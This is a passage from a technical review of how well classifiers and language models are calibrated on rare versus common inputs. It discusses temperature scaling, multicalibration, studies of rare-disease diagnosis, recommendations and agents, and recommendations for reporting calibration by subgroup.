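A correction fitted on common inputs can also worsen calibration on other inputs. In the sketch experiment, a single temperature nearly doubled ECE. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling also harmed EVA at the two highest levels of corruption, leaving its ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction did. If a model is underconfident by 0.09 on ordinary photographs and calibrated on badly corrupted ones, raising its confidence by 0.09 everywhere fixes the first group and makes it overconfident by 0.09 on the second. Yet temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, so someone who tested only on ordinary photographs would see strong reason to use it.

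With other models, temperature scaling does not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature for satellite image models on clear images and applied it to cloudy ones, and ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat. Replacing the classifier's last stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that accounts for how far an input is from known examples, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud with similar accuracy.

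Corrections designed for shifts have a mixed record on real ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. One of the corrections they tested changes the temperature according to an image's distance from its nearest neighbours. Methods aimed at shifts did not necessarily improve significantly on simpler ones. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the correction worked better, whichever correction was used. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary data, which a test on the shifted images alone would not have shown. On both shifted and ordinary data, models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better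 calibrated than models trained from scratch.

Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared two corrections under four controlled conditions, C1 to C4, within one dataset. The table shows the change in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Condition | Temperature scaling | Isotonic recalibration |
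|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 |

An initial pooled analysis missed the change of sign in C3, which Virdee says made isotonic recalibration look benign overall. But if the four conditions were equally large, the pooled change would be +0.030, a clear harm, and C3 would need about 92% of the cases to bring it to zero. Pooling mainly hid an exception to the harm, and C3's change of −0.0037 could be due to chance, since there are no confidence intervals to rule that out.

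The poor performance of isotonic recalibration is harder to explain. After it, the calibration slope was between 0.14 and 0.27, where 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.2 and no other bias, a stated probability of 0.88 corresponds to a true one of only 0.60. Such extreme probabilities suggest that the curve was fitted to too few cases and followed chance patterns in them. Anyone who fits a flexible correction to a small group of rare inputs runs the same risk. However, the four conditions are not levels of rarity, so the study did not test rare inputs directly.

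### Calibrating many groups at once

Multicalibration requires a classifier to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection:

P(event happens | stated probability = p, input is in group g) = p, for every p and every g.

Multicalibration requires a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated on every group in a set. The groups can overlap, and there can be many of them. The simplest case has two groups, common inputs and rare ones. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 with a procedure that repeatedly finds a group where the probabilities are miscalibrated and corrects them. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that each correction also lowers the squared error but makes the classifier more complex. Xiong and colleagues describe ProCal as a version of multicalibration with groups based on proximity.

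Since each correction lowers the error, a network that already has the lowest possible error should have no violations left to correct. This is the basic reason why ordinary training can produce multicalibration by itself. The argument is weakest for rare inputs. If probabilities are too high by an average of e in a group that makes up a share w of all cases, lowering them by e reduces the Brier score by

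w × e².

If rare inputs make up 2% of cases, a network can be overconfident by 0.10 on them and still come within 0.0002 of the best possible score. The argument also concerns error on new cases, and a network can reach a very low error on its training data but still do badly on new rare inputs, as the accuracy drop of 31.67 points illustrates.

Experiments suggest that a separate multicalibration step is not always worth the data it uses. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), earlier work found that on some benchmarks, standard methods such as isotonic regression achieved better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data for a separate step. The extra step can help more when a classifier starts out badly calibrated. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found that classifiers trained on indirect or incomplete labels initially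 violated multicalibration more than those trained on ordinary labels, so the correction had more room to improve them.

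## Are language models worse calibrated on rare subjects and unusual tasks?

Language models are often badly overconfident on rare subjects. In a 2026 study of medical diagnosis, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. But the pattern has exceptions. Rare subjects also tend to be difficult, and a test that varied only difficulty produced large calibration errors too, so these studies can't yet show how much of the overconfidence comes from rarity itself.

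### Which probability, and the probability of what?

A language model writes text, so researchers have to choose how to get a probability from it. One option is to use its token probabilities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a model a multiple-choice question, read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the confidence in A is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

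The other option is to ask the model to state a percentage, which also works for free-text answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The ECEs were similar, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated and token probabilities tended to be higher. Token probabilities are hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes a very likely next token whether or not the reasoning was sound.

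Comparisons between subjects should also use confidence from the same point in the process, because the Brier score can change with timing even when the probabilities are calibrated. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a question, stated before it reasons, from the probability that its finished answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. Before reasoning, the calibrated confidence is 0.6, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. After reasoning, its confidence might be 0.9 on five attempts in eight and 0.1 on the rest. If those probabilities are also calibrated, the Brier score is 0.09.

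Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both the probability of answering a question correctly and the probability that a particular answer was correct. They scored the first against the model's success rate over repeated attempts and the second against whether that answer was correct. Scoring each probability against its own target consistently reduced calibration error on three question-answering benchmarks that differed from the mathematics used in training.

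### Rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues gave diagnostic systems a list of each patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature. The language models returned up to five ranked diagnoses with a stated confidence for each. The sample had 2,000 patient records, including 939 from patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 10 people per million. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right:

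| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Search of disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The ECEs of 0.42 and 0.73 are for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy fell by 36 percentage points between the two groups. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was about 0.8 in both groups. This estimate is approximate because the ECE calculation used a slightly different rule for deciding whether a diagnosis was right.

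Grouping patients by their true disease makes even a calibrated system look overconfident on the ultra-rare group, but that system would look underconfident on other patients. Qwen2.5-VL-32B appears overconfident on both groups, and language models were also inaccurate on diseases of undocumented prevalence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is therefore probably overconfident overall, but the rise from 0.42 to 0.73 overstates how much rarity worsened its calibration.

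The choice of probability also affected whether confidence could separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. On ultra-rare diseases, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an AUROC of 0.905, so right diagnoses usually had higher confidence than wrong ones. The average log-probability of the model's tokens had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases but only 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong diagnoses tended to have higher log-probabilities than right ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, stated confidence was no better than chance on ultra-rare diseases (AUROC 0.509).

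The last row of the accuracy table, for the search system, is a partial check on difficulty. This system compares a patient's findings with published profiles of 8,553 diseases, and its accuracy fell much less on ultra-rare diseases than the language models' accuracy did. This suggests that the findings of patients with ultra-rare diseases contained useful evidence that the language models did not use.

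However, some profiles drew on the same publications as the patient records. The 25.6% accuracy excludes profile entries supported only by the patient's own publication. Removing every entry which that publication supported, even those with other sources, reduced accuracy to 5.2%, but this also removes genuine medical knowledge. On three outside collections with 243 patients with ultra-rare diseases, accuracy was 23.0% overall and ranged from 0% to 54% between collections.

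Jiang and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because rarer diseases are less well known, rather than because they are less common, by comparing diseases with equal numbers of records in their collection. About 95% of the accuracy difference between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. But the number of records is only a rough substitute for how often a disease appeared in a model's training data. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study that found no drop in accuracy for rarer diseases and attributed the differences it did find to how often diseases appear in the medical literature.

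### A ceiling on the accuracy of confident answers

One might hope to use an inaccurate model safely by accepting only its most confident answers. Whether this can work depends first on how many answers are right at all. Suppose a model has accuracy p on N cases, and we accept a fraction c of its answers. There are pN right answers in total and cN accepted ones, so

accuracy of accepted answers ≤ min(1, p/c).

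Qwen2.5-VL-32B returned usable answers for 901 patients with ultra-rare conditions and got about 39 right. If a hospital accepted only the 90 answers (one tenth) with the highest confidence, at most 39 of them, or 43%, could be right, even if every right answer ranked above every wrong one. Across the eight small models that Jiang and colleagues tested, this ceiling ranged from 7% to 46%, so no confidence score could have made half the accepted answers right without changing the answers themselves.

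Recalibration can't make a model more accurate, but it can make the model's confidence reflect how often it is wrong. A calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. If Qwen2.5-VL-32B were calibrated on patients with ultra-rare diseases, its mean confidence would be 0.043, so at most 0.043/0.5, or 8.6%, of its diagnoses could have a confidence of 0.5 or more.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better. Its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases was above 10%, so the most confident tenth of its answers could all have been right. With ties broken in its favour, about 76% of that tenth were right without reasoning and 79% with it. The most confident 2–3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers could also all have been right, but only about 11% were.

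### Unpopular products

In a test of product recommendations, language models' confidence did not fall when their accuracy dropped sharply. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, gave four language models the 30 films, toys or local businesses that a user had most recently chosen or reviewed. The models recommended ten more and stated their confidence. A recommendation counted as right if the item existed in the catalogue, whether or not the user would have liked it.

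Ravikumar divided users by the popularity of another item they had chosen, which the models did not see. For toys, ECE was higher in the unpopular half for every model:

| Model | Popular half | Unpopular half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.588 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.331 | 0.496 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.418 | 0.571 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.238 | 0.349 |

When the hidden item was obscure rather than popular, the share of Mistral's recommendations that existed fell from 52.1% to 28.2%, and Claude's fell from 50.0% to 40.0%, while mean confidence stayed about the same. Splitting by the hidden item's popularity does not create overconfidence the way splitting patients by diagnosis does, because popularity is not the outcome. But the models were not told how popular the hidden item was, and could only infer a user's taste for obscure toys from the 30 items they saw.

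The other catalogues provide counter-evidence. For local businesses, the differences were small, and Llama's ECE was slightly lower in the unpopular half (0.112) than in the popular one (0.120). Too few users had unpopular films to compare the two halves, but all four models were underconfident on films overall. Their mean confidence was 77.8–86.2%, while 97.3–99.4% of the films they recommended existed.

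For every combination of model and catalogue, mean confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating the quality of their recommendations instead of the chance that an item existed. If so, the ECE compares those ratings with something they were not meant to predict. Mentioning the catalogue in the prompt did not reliably fix this. For local businesses, it lowered Claude's mean confidence from 67.2% to 53.0% even though the share of recommendations that existed rose to 91.1%.

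The rule for matching titles could reverse the result. In a sample of toy recommendations, a common fuzzy-matching rule placed 93.8% of the titles in the catalogue, while a human annotator placed 48.9% there. The models would look underconfident under the fuzzy rule and overconfident under the annotator's matches. Ravikumar used a language model to match titles because its errors largely offset each other, but it still misjudged about 22% of the toys in the sample.

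Rejecting low-confidence recommendations changed the share of non-existent items by at most 1.65 percentage points. About half of the toys existed, so a perfect confidence score could have selected half of the recommendations with no errors, but the stated confidence contained almost no information about which items existed.

### Finding miscalibrated regions without preset groups

Prevalence and popularity are only two of many ways to divide questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for miscalibrated regions without choosing groups first. They start with the residual of each answer,

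r = y − f,

where f is the confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. A negative average means overconfidence, so the sign is the opposite of the calibration gap's.

A single residual is mostly noise, so the method averages over similar inputs. A small neural network converts the language model's internal representation of each prompt into a new list of numbers. The estimated error at an input x is then

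Σ K(x, x_i) r_i / Σ K(x, x_i), with K(x, x_i) = exp(−distance² / σ²).

The kernel K gives nearby cases more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If ten neighbours have equal weight, the model's confidence is 0.8 on each, and six of its answers are right, the estimate is (6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.8)/10 = −0.2, so the model is overconfident by 0.2 in that neighbourhood.

The network learns to make the average squared estimate as large as possible. Suppose confidence is 0.2 too high on half of the inputs and 0.2 too low on the other half. If neighbourhoods mix the two halves evenly, the errors cancel and the average square is 0. If the network separates the halves, the average square is 0.04.

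The network could also inflate the estimated errors by placing every training case far from all others, so that each estimate would equal the case's own residual. Even for perfectly calibrated answers at 0.8, the average squared residual is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, four times the value for the real pattern. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a penalty if the weights around a case total less than 20. They choose σ and the strength of the penalty on separate validation cases, picking the settings that most improve the Brier score when they add the estimated errors to the confidences. They use a third set of cases for the final results.

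This penalty limits what the method can find among rare inputs. Training uses batches of 1,024 cases, so a total weight of 20 is about 2% of a batch. The penalty discourages the network from giving a smaller group its own neighbourhood, so the group's errors may be masked by those of more common inputs.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested twelve base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen3, Ministral-3, Llama and Gemma-3 families. The models predicted which of two responses a person preferred (HH-RLHF) and answered questions from medical exams (MedMCQA) and many academic subjects (MMLU and MMLU-Pro). For each model and benchmark, the researchers marked regions with an estimated error beyond ±0.05, then used a smoothed version of ECE to compare calibration in the worse region with calibration overall.

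| Benchmark | Largest excess error in the worse region | Models whose 95% interval reached zero |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.132 (Qwen3-8B) | 4 of 12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.084 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 6 of 12 |
| MMLU | 0.124 (Llama-3.2-3B) | 1 of 12 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.110 (Gemma-3-1B) | 8 of 12 |

In 19 of the 48 combinations, including every Qwen3 and Gemma-3 model on MedMCQA, there was no clear evidence that any region was worse calibrated than the model overall. A model with no such region may still be uniformly overconfident. The intervals for MMLU-Pro were wide because its test set had only about 1,200 questions. The region with the largest excess error on that benchmark contained only 0.7% of them, or about eight questions, so the excess could easily be noise.

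Searching for the worst region could produce some excess error by chance. To measure how much, the researchers shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times for each of six combinations of model and dataset, repeating the whole search each time. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the excess error was 0.135 with the real labels and averaged 0.063 with shuffled ones. It was also higher with the real labels in the other five combinations.

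In the 18 combinations with an excess error of at least 0.06, the worse region contained 41% of the test cases on average, so these regions are generally not small groups of unusual questions. On MMLU-Pro, the regions for Qwen3-8B also did not match subject categories. The study shows that calibration can vary widely among inputs with similar confidence, but it does not show that calibration is worse on rare inputs.

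The estimated errors can also be used to correct confidence locally, lowering it where the estimate is negative and raising it where the estimate is positive. Averaged over the twelve models, this local correction reduced calibration error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without harming cases that were already well calibrated. Isotonic recalibration and temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often made those well-calibrated cases worse. The test somewhat favours the local correction, because the same estimates defined the regions and supplied the correction. The local correction's advantage over isotonic recalibration was largest where the estimated errors varied most.

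### Late steps in long tasks

An agent works through a task in several steps, and its late steps can be unusual because many tasks finish early. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B as it answered questions by looking up articles, and found that pooling all steps hid its overconfidence at late ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often on the same test (71.7% against 65.7%) but was worse calibrated, with a pooled error of 0.248 against 0.125. Gemini was overconfident at every step, so its errors did not cancel as Qwen's did. Its calibration gap still grew from 0.245 at early steps to 0.608 at late ones, though there were only 13 late predictions.

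Two smaller models then carried out simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. At each step, they stated the probability that the task would eventually succeed. The middle columns give the calibration gap:

| Model | Steps 1–10 | Steps 41–50 | Pooled calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.650 |

Later steps were a sign of difficulty, because successful attempts tended to finish early while failing ones ran towards the limit. They were not especially rare, since most of these tasks reached step 20. The models did not lower their confidence enough as attempts went on. For Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, a simple formula using only the step number had a Brier score of 0.168, much better than the model's own forecasts, which scored 0.300.

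The models also gave a probability that each individual action was right. These probabilities were too low, increasingly so at late steps, while the forecasts of final success were too high. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap for individual actions went from −0.225 at early steps to −0.311 at late ones. A model can therefore be underconfident about one event and overconfident about another at the same time.

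Recalibration did not make Llama's forecasts informative. The original forecasts tended to be higher for attempts that failed, with an AUROC of 0.293. Isotonic recalibration reduced the pooled calibration error to less than 0.001 by replacing nearly every forecast with the average success rate.

### Difficulty without rarity

To isolate the effect of difficulty, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a set of questions about how long people live. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The subject stays the same, but the narrower ranges are much harder to hit. US life tables give the true probability to compare with the model's, so the result does not depend on when any one person died.

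Across eleven models, the averages for the narrowest and widest ranges were:

| Range around the guess | Mean confidence | True probability | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +0.246 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −0.115 |

This is the hard–easy effect, which psychologists have long observed in people, who are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It arises if confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Here accuracy rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest questions to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. The same mechanism could explain why the recommendation models were underconfident on films and overconfident on toys.

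LifeEval varies difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same, so it doesn't measure the effect of rarity. None of the other studies separates rarity from difficulty. Accuracy fell along with disease prevalence and toy popularity, and the agents' late steps came mostly from difficult tasks. The search of disease profiles comes closest, but it tests only whether the rare cases were solvable, not whether confidence was as well calibrated on them as on equally difficult common cases.

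By a rough calculation, difficulty could account for most of the rise in Qwen2.5-VL-32B's ECE on ultra-rare diseases. For the six models in LifeEval that were not marketed as reasoning models, overconfidence rose by about 0.73 times the fall in the best achievable probability. If the same rate applied to Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 36-point drop in accuracy, its calibration gap would grow by about 0.27, and the observed rise in ECE was 0.31. Diagnosis is a very different task from LifeEval's, so this doesn't show that rarity had no effect. Separating the effects of rarity and difficulty would require rare and common questions matched on confidence or accuracy, as Xiong and colleagues matched images on confidence.

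Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval. The five tested had a mean confidence of 53.5%, a mean true probability of 54.2%, and an average ECE of 0.037. The other six had a mean confidence of 66.5%, a mean true probability of 52.8%, and an average ECE of 0.150. The reasoning models' overconfidence rose by only 0.17 per unit of difficulty. For Claude Haiku 3, the rate was almost 1, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The two groups also differ in age and size, so reasoning may not be the only cause. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro was still overconfident at every step of its agent tasks.

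## How should a comparison between common and rare inputs be reported?

Authors should report results for common and rare inputs alongside the pooled result, with the number of cases and an interval for each. They should also say how they defined "rare" and whether they chose the definition before seeing the results. Few studies report all of this. The main checklist for medical prediction models includes results by subgroup but doesn't specify calibration, and a 2026 review of 48 fertility models found none that reported calibration within subgroups.

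### A complete report table

To check a claim about rare inputs, a reader needs:

- the stratifying variable, including any features and reference data behind it, because another variable may mark different inputs as rare
- the cut-off, because moving it changes which cases count
- when the authors chose both, because someone who tries many splits can pick the most striking one
- the number of cases in each stratum, because it limits how precise the other figures can be
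- accuracy and mean confidence, because the same gap can separate 0.95 from 0.85 or 0.60 from 0.50
- the signed calibration gap, because its direction tells users whether to trust the answers less or more
- a proper score with its calibration and refinement parts, because rare inputs may simply be harder
- intervals, because a gap in a small stratum may be noise
- the pooled score, because it shows what readers would have concluded without the split.

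Suppose the 10,000-case example comes from an image classifier. The authors measure each image's mean distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a validation set, using features from an independent network. They call an image rare if its distance exceeds that of 98% of validation images, and they fixed this rule before scoring the classifier. Their table would look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

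| | Common inputs | Rare inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Right answers | 8,918 | 82 | 9,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.910 (0.904 to 0.916) | 0.41 (0.34 to 0.48) | 0.900 (0.894 to 0.906) |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Calibration gap | −0.010 (−0.016 to −0.004) | +0.49 (0.42 to 0.56) | 0.000 (−0.006 to 0.006) |
| Brier score | 0.082 (0.077 to 0.087) | 0.48 (0.43 to 0.54) | 0.090 (0.085 to 0.095) |
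| Calibration part | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.0000 |
| Refinement part | 0.0819 | 0.2419 | 0.0900 |

A careful author could draw two sentences from it:

> On the 200 test images least like the validation images, the classifier's mean confidence was 90%, but only 41% of its answers were right (95% interval 34% to 48%). The pooled calibration gap was zero only because slight underconfidence on the other 9,800 images offset this overconfidence.

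The table doesn't show that rarity caused the overconfidence, or that the classifier would be equally overconfident on images that are unusual in some other way.

The signed gap alone isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions at different confidence levels can cancel within a stratum. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that predicted and observed event rates matched almost exactly among Black, white, female and male patients, but the mean absolute calibration error was 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008–0.012 for the other groups. The signed gaps could not have shown this small difference. In the table above, the calibration part of the Brier score would detect this kind of error.

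If people will act on the probabilities at a known threshold, the report should also cover the resulting decisions. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, each with a predicted risk of either 0.8 or 0.2. The predictions are perfectly calibrated overall. But if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.5, they will wrongly treat ten men whose true risk is 0.4 and wrongly leave untreated ten women whose true risk is 0.6. A pooled calibration check would not reveal either error.

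### Combining the strata into one number

Leaderboards and purchasing decisions often require a single score, and the weights given to common and rare inputs can decide which classifier scores better. We can compare the classifier in the table, A, with a more cautious one, B. On common inputs, B's confidence is 0.89 and it gets 89% right, for a Brier score of 0.098. On rare inputs, its confidence is 0.41 and it gets 41% right, for a Brier score of 0.242.

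| How the strata are combined | Weight of rare inputs | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size in the test set | 0.02 | 0.090 | 0.101 | A |
| By cost, if errors on rare inputs cost five times as much | 0.09 | 0.119 | 0.111 | B |
| By expected use, if 10% of inputs will be rare | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.112 | B |
| Equally | 0.50 | 0.282 | 0.170 | B |
| Worst stratum only | 1.00 | 0.482 | 0.242 | B |

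B is perfectly calibrated on both strata, but A has the better size-weighted score because it is slightly more accurate on the common inputs. B scores better once rare inputs get more than about 6.2% of the weight. This threshold is 0.0159/(0.0159 + 0.2401), where 0.0159 is A's advantage on common inputs and 0.2401 is B's advantage on rare ones. Publishing this break-even point is more useful than defending one set of weights, because a reader who expects 1% or 20% of inputs to be rare can then choose between A and B. B is also better if an error on a rare input matters more than about 3.2 times as much as one on a common input.

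Under all five methods, a classifier still gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, because the strata depend only on the input. But each method has drawbacks. Weighting by size gives the rare stratum little influence on the score. Equal weights make sense only if half of the inputs in use will be rare or errors on rare inputs matter proportionally more. They also make the score noisier. A's standard error rises from about 0.002 to 0.014 because half of the score now depends on 200 cases. The worst-stratum score ignores every other stratum, and with the Brier score it may pick out the hardest stratum instead of the worst calibrated one. Weights by expected use are the easiest to justify, but they require a forecast of the mix and assume that performance within each stratum will stay the same.

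Azizmalayeri and colleagues show how the conclusion depends on where a model will be used. At four of their five Dutch hospitals, a model built elsewhere had a worse Brier score than in its original validation. When the researchers reweighted each hospital's patients to match the mix in the development data, the difference shrank or vanished at three of the four, so the model still seemed suitable for the hospitals that supplied its data. For use at the new hospitals, the unweighted score is the relevant one, because it fully includes patients unlike those in the development data. The researchers recommend adapting the model where such patients were numerous, but consider it acceptable to use the model as it is and flag those patients where they were few.

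Rankings in real benchmarks can also change with how the groups are weighted. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents that build medical prediction models. An agent called AIDE had the highest average ECE over all 15 tasks, 0.128, against 0.072–0.086 for the other three. But on tasks that required predicting survival over time, AIDE had the lowest, 0.045. Someone who chose an agent for survival models by its overall average would reject the one that was best calibrated for them. The groups here are types of task, not common and rare inputs.

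Instead of giving a single number, a report can also set a minimum standard for every stratum. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, prefer setting a minimum acceptable performance for all groups to equalising scores regardless of the consequences. This makes sense for rare inputs too, because a developer could equalise A's two Brier scores by making it worse on common inputs. Under a rule that no stratum's calibration gap may exceed 0.10, A fails, and making it worse on common inputs wouldn't help it pass.

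### What guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) contains a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test medical prediction models. Under item 23a, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. Other items cover sample size justification, the choice of measures, and the number of patients and events. The checklist doesn't mention calibration within subgroups, so a paper can satisfy item 23a by reporting AUROC for men and for women.

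The checklist also doesn't mention unusual patients as a subgroup. The closest item, 20c, calls for comparing the test data with the development data on important predictors. That could show that many patients look unusual, but not how good the predictions for them are.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers 32 measures and recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. The last plot groups patients by outcome, so it can show how well the model separates the two groups but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

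Matos and colleagues reviewed 42 papers and found 63 metrics for comparing a model's behaviour between social groups. Twelve of these compare how well the model ranks patients in each group, and only five compare calibration. The reviewers advise caution when comparing Brier scores or ECE between groups, and recommend reporting ECE with a calibration plot for every subgroup. They note that studies rarely give confidence intervals for such metrics, even though many groups are small.

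### What studies report

*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of fertility models. Of these, 28 reported calibration in some form, 18 gave a number for it, and none gave it by subgroup. Ranking ability varied between subgroups, with one model's AUROC at 0.628 for women with polycystic ovary syndrome and 0.799 for women with endometriosis. As the reviewers point out, such differences partly reflect how much risk varies within each subgroup, so calibration is the better test of whether a model works well for each one.

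Older papers show a similar preference for AUROC. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined 45 influential papers on heart disease and COVID-19. Comparing AUROC between groups was somewhat common, but none of the papers used formal fairness metrics. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou and colleagues report calibration (ECE) by type of task, but compare patients by age, sex and race using only measures of ranking. Their results show that such measures can miss large differences in calibration. Two models for the same diabetes task had AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.671, but ECEs of 0.006 and 0.154.

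Some recent studies report calibration by subgroup. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths among intensive care patients, gives the signed gap and size of each group. It flags two gaps larger than 0.02 in absolute value: +0.0243 among 895 Black patients, and −0.0303 among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. Together, these contribute only about −0.003 to the pooled gap for all 9,806 patients. The study doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, but readers can use the group sizes to estimate the noise in each gap. If about 10% of each group died, the standard errors would be roughly 0.010 and 0.007, so the second gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the first.

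*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a heart transplant study, ran 112 tests for differences in calibration by sex and by race. Three had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the five or six expected if there were no real differences. The smallest p-value was 0.002, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/112, or about 0.0004. Readers can make these comparisons only because the study reports the total number of tests.

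The comparison also needs a stated minimum group size. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) compares models that predict deaths. Their overall AUROCs were similar, about 0.78–0.82, but they performed badly on different subgroups. Requiring at least 50 patients per subgroup gave reasonably stable results without discarding too many subgroups. Fifty patients is still few for measuring a single gap, since an accuracy near 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.14.

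Language model developers often publish no calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports or model cards (short documents that accompany a model) for nine releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All gave results on many benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although OpenAI had done so for GPT-4. They propose reporting a calibration score next to every benchmark result, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. That would be an improvement, but a single score per benchmark would still pool common and rare inputs.

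### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited melanoma classifiers for both AUROC and calibration. They tested the top three entries in a 2020 competition on its 10,982 test images, including 261 melanomas, and on 603 images collected later at a New York cancer centre, including 95 melanomas. The winner's AUROC fell from 0.949 on the competition images to 0.850 on the later ones. The third-placed entry had the highest AUROC on the competition images, 0.953, but fell to 0.704 on the later ones, below the 0.735 of a simple baseline.

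The counts are essential for interpreting the subgroup results. On the new images, the winner's highest AUROC for any skin type was 0.947, for the darkest type present. That group had only 22 images, three of them melanomas. There are 3 × 19 = 57 ways to pair a melanoma with a harmless lesion, and an AUROC of 0.947 means the classifier ranked 54 of them correctly.

The counts also reveal an inconsistency. The results table lists 16 melanomas among 46 lesions of the lightest skin type, which leaves 30 harmless ones. But it also lists 19 false alarms for the winner and a specificity (the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared) of 49%. Those figures fit 37 harmless lesions, 18 of them correctly cleared, which would leave only nine melanomas.

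For calibration, Dominique and colleagues tested the winner and two of the networks it combines. Their method, which Jean Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for miscalibrated groups instead of checking a fixed list:

1. Train several models to predict the classifier's errors from age, sex, the site of the lesion and other information.
2. On held-out images where a model predicts an error in a given direction, add up the actual errors, weighted by the predicted ones.
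3. Take the largest total among the models and compare it with totals simulated under perfect calibration.
4. Shuffle one variable at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

The test rejected perfect calibration in every case. Age was usually the most important variable after the predicted risk, while skin type was not especially important.

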